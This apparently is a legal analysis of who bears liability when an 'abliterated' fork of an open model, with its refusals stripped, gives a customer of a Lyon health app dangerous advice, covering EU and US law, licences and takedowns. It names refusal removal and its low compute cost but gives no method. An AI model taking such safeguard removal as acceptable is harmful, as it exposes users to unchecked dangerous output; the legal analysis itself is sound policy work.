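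A standard estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. If the producer in the Lyon case used 100 million tokens, the fine-tuning took

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same formula gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 8.1 × 10²³, and the producer used one fifty-thousandth of it.

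Modifiers who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it use a fallback threshold. For most models, this is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The producer is still about 2,000 times below that and would have to train on roughly 206 billion tokens to reach it. For models in the most capable class, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵.

Computation is a poor measure of this kind of change. Abliteration and quantization use far too little of it to reach any of these thresholds, even for a model as large as GLM-5.3. The European Commission could still decide that a particular fork had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only an indicator. But its *General FAQ* presents the threshold as deliberately high, so that most people who adapt models have no duties as providers. A modifier who exceeds it has to document only the modification.

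*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses the wider problem that policymakers have started by placing duties on the developers of foundation models, although others then modify those models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends that providers and licensees address the question in their contracts. That is sensible when two companies negotiate, but the Lyon company downloaded a file from a stranger without negotiating a contract.

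The guidelines aren't binding and don't apply to liability law, so a fork far below the one-third threshold could still be a substantial modification under the Product Liability Directive.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the one-third test. One change it lists delays the rules on high-risk AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, which could have mattered to the Lyon company if its app counts as a medical device.

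The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. So far its AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The same article reports that, under a new set of answers from the office, a modifier's duties depend on how much they change the model and who controls the resulting system.

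The AI Office also gained sole responsibility for supervising some applications, but only where the same company or group provides both the model and the application, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. The Lyon app doesn't qualify, so French authorities would be largely responsible for supervising it.

### The original developer

The developer's first defence is the model's release date. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), products that reached the market before the new directive applies stay under the old rules unless they are substantially modified. Most base models available in January 2027 will have been released before then. The old rules come from a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product.

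If the developer released the model later, it could try to show that the defect probably didn't exist at release, since the official version would have sent the customer to a pharmacist. The customer could reply that refusals anyone can remove are themselves a defect. The developer couldn't claim it had no way of knowing they could be removed, because researchers published the basis of abliteration in 2024. But the test is what safety the public may expect, and so far no developer of a capable open model has shown that its model's refusals can't be removed.

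The customer could also argue from the licence. A manufacturer stays liable for substantial modifications within its control, including modifications by others that it "authorises or consents to". Open licences expressly allow modification, and if that counts as consent, the original developer could be liable for a fork it has never seen.

The recitals only partly settle whether a developer has consented to a fork's changes. Under them, a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone adding a component just by making it technically possible or by not forbidding it. An open licence goes further because it grants permission, but a court would probably hesitate to treat one general permission as consent to thousands of unknown edits. The developer also has little practical control over copies that people have already downloaded.

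A developer might protect itself from liability for forks by using a licence that forbids people to remove safeguards. But the European Commission doesn't regard a licence as free and open-source if it restricts how people use or modify the model, except through attribution or share-alike terms. The developer would then lose the AI Act's exemption from some documentation duties, so the exemption gives developers a reason to leave out such a ban.

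### The hub and the anonymous uploader

If someone develops a model and uploads it to a repository, the Commission treats the uploader as the provider, not the repository. The repository's main duties come from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. Under that law, a host isn't liable for illegal material its users store as long as it doesn't know about the material or, in a claim for damages, know facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps this protection only if it acts quickly.

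Hosts must also let people report illegal content and give uploaders reasons when they restrict it, but they have no general duty to monitor what they store. The heaviest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has far fewer users than that worldwide, although the legal count can include visitors without accounts.

These rules do little to help the customer in Lyon because hosting a text model that never refuses requests isn't generally illegal. If somebody had told the hub that the fork gave dangerous medical advice, the hub might have had a good reason to remove it, but probably no legal duty to do so.

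If a victim can't identify a liable business in the EU, the Product Liability Directive makes a distributor liable unless it names such a business, or its own supplier, within a month. The same rule covers some online marketplaces where consumers buy from traders. A site that offers free downloads doesn't fit that description well, and the rule wouldn't apply in the Lyon case anyway, because the customer knows who sold her the app.

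To identify a fork's producer, a claimant would first have to learn from the company that used the fork which file it was. The hub hosting the file may hold the uploader's email address, connection records and, for paid accounts, billing details, but the claimant would normally need a court order to get them. In the United States, a claimant can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then ask the court for a subpoena to the hub.

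This search works against an uploader who used an ordinary email account at home, but often fails against one who used a disposable address and hid their connection. Even if she identifies the uploader, they may live in a country where a French judgment is hard to enforce, or have no money to pay it. Realistically, the most her lawyer can expect from the search is evidence about the fork.

### The same injury in the United States

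If the company and the customer were American, state law would decide most of the claim. To prove negligence, the customer would have to show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused her injury. Using an untested, uncensored fork to answer medical questions looks careless, so her case against the company would be fairly strong.

Her case against the producer, the repackager or the developer would be weaker. Each could argue that the company's decision to use the fork in a health app was the real cause. A producer who knew health companies were using the fork would find this harder to argue than one who had published it for fiction writers.

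Product liability can apply without proof of carelessness, but it generally covers only businesses that sell products, so hobbyists are again mostly not liable. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company go ahead in May 2025. The judge distinguished defects in the app from the ideas it expressed, and let a claim continue against Google as an alleged supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on either point.

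Under a California law in force since January 2026 (AB 316), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. People who make forks appear to count as having modified one. They can still argue that they weren't careless or that their change didn't cause the injury.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". A hub has a good argument that a fork is information from its uploader. A claimant could answer that the suit concerns a dangerous product, not publishing. A federal appeals court accepted that kind of argument in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), but that case was about a company's design of its own app, and a hub doesn't design the forks its users upload.

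The company would have more trouble using Section 230, because its own service generated the answer. It could argue that the answer came from the producer's model, but the company chose that model and wrote the instructions for it. Courts haven't settled how far the law covers text that an AI system composes. Section 230 never protects against federal criminal charges or claims under intellectual property law.

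### American rules on developers

Current American rules on advanced AI would do little to help this customer. According to Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework for safety checks before release, but it leaves out open-source models.

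California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about forty times the estimate for the model in the Lyon case. These developers must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The state attorney general enforces the law, and an injured customer can't use it to claim compensation.

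A hobbyist who slightly modifies a frontier model probably doesn't become a developer under SB 53, which defines a developer as someone who trained a frontier model or began to train one. The modified model might still count as a frontier model, because the law's computation limit applies to the original training and later fine-tuning combined.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer in early December 2026, could change the developer's position. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. For a customer like this one, the developer's liability would depend largely on whether a stranger's fork still counted as the developer's model and whether a bad answer counted as an action. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

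### Models that generate abuse material

Lawmakers have been much more willing to regulate the tools themselves when those tools make sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned supplying in the EU any AI system that is made for this purpose or lacks reasonable measures to prevent it. According to Mayer Brown, the ban covers images, video and audio. It also applies to anyone who deploys a system to make such material.

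The requirement for reasonable measures matters for forks because it applies whatever the supplier's purpose. A business that offers an image generator in the EU without a filter now risks breaking the law, and most of the generators AI Forensics examined on Hugging Face had no filter. It is less clear whether the ban covers a bare file of weights, because the ban applies to AI systems and a model needs other software before anyone can use it. Hobbyists may again argue that they don't supply anything commercially.

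The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of real people, including realistic AI fakes, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims can't use this process to have the fork that made the image removed.

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 set out an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The word "adapted" fits a fork trained for that purpose. The offence probably doesn't cover a text model whose producer removed its refusals for other reasons.

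Australia regulates both the tools and the sites that distribute models, which is how its regulator, eSafety, got Hugging Face to change its terms. eSafety also warned a British company whose three "nudify" services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. The company, which had marketed features for undressing "any girl", withdrew the services from Australia. This shows that a regulator can influence a foreign business if it can identify the business and the business wants to avoid penalties. An anonymous producer with no income from a fork has much less reason to cooperate.

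### What licences and disclaimers can do

Meta's Llama 2 licence (2023) excludes liability for lost profits and indirect damages under any legal theory, including negligence and product liability. Such a clause may stop the Lyon company recovering its lost business from a developer. It doesn't bind the customer, who never accepted the licence. The company can't use its own terms to avoid her claim either, because under the Product Liability Directive a contract can't limit an injured person's rights.

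A disclaimer can matter more after a company has paid the person who was harmed. The company can normally ask other liable businesses to contribute, but not a small or very small firm that supplied the faulty software if the company agreed by contract not to seek repayment from it.

Licences can also give a developer some power over forks. According to ConductAtlas, Meta can end the Llama 3 licence agreement if someone breaches it, and that person must then delete the model. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, the person who modifies the model owns the modifications, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. Meta can therefore object to how someone uses its model while pointing out that the changes belong to someone else.

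Only the developer, or another rights holder, can enforce a model's licence terms. A customer can't require a fork's producer to follow Meta's rules, for example. Copyright also may not protect weights, because a training process, not a human author, produces the numbers. If it doesn't, the licence works only as a contract, and someone who got the file from a repackager may never have agreed to it. Many forks also drop the licence terms of the models they are based on.

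Two examples of enforcement involve Meta. In March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a project that helped people download its first Llama model (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories because Meta alleged that all or most copies of the project infringed its rights in the same way. A host that knows how copies are related can therefore act against all of them at once.

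The other example concerns uncensored forks directly. A representative of Meta sent a legal notice to Weidmann's abliteration project, which then removed all its Llama derivatives from the repositories it controls, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. The tool stayed available, and the project set up a copy in Germany.

A developer can send Hugging Face a similar copyright request. If the uploader objects, the site may restore the fork unless the developer starts legal action within 14 US business days, according to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*. American copyright law usually requires an anonymous uploader who objects to give a name and address, which will deter some. Developers also have little commercial reason to pursue thousands of hobbyists, and developers who release models under permissive licences such as MIT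 or Apache 2.0 have given up most of the grounds for doing so.

### Party, duty and gap

| Party | Main duty | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Meet the AI Act's rules for model providers, and supply a model that isn't defective | Can argue that the defect arose later. The effect of a licence that permits modification is untested |
| Producer | Take reasonable care. If acting commercially, accept a manufacturer's liability for substantial changes | Hobbyists fall outside EU product liability, and removing refusals takes too little computation to trigger the AI Act test |
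| Repackager | The same as the producer | Often anonymous and working for free, with no duty to test the converted copy |
| Hub | Act on illegal content once it knows about it | An uncensored text model isn't generally illegal, and Section 230 may protect hubs in the United States |
| Deploying company | Sell a safe product, and compensate people it injures | May be unable to recover the money from anyone who made the fork. Some harms, such as financial loss, fall outside the directive |
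| User | Obey the law and take reasonable care | An injured customer may not know that a fork was involved. Someone who misuses a fork offline may leave no trace |
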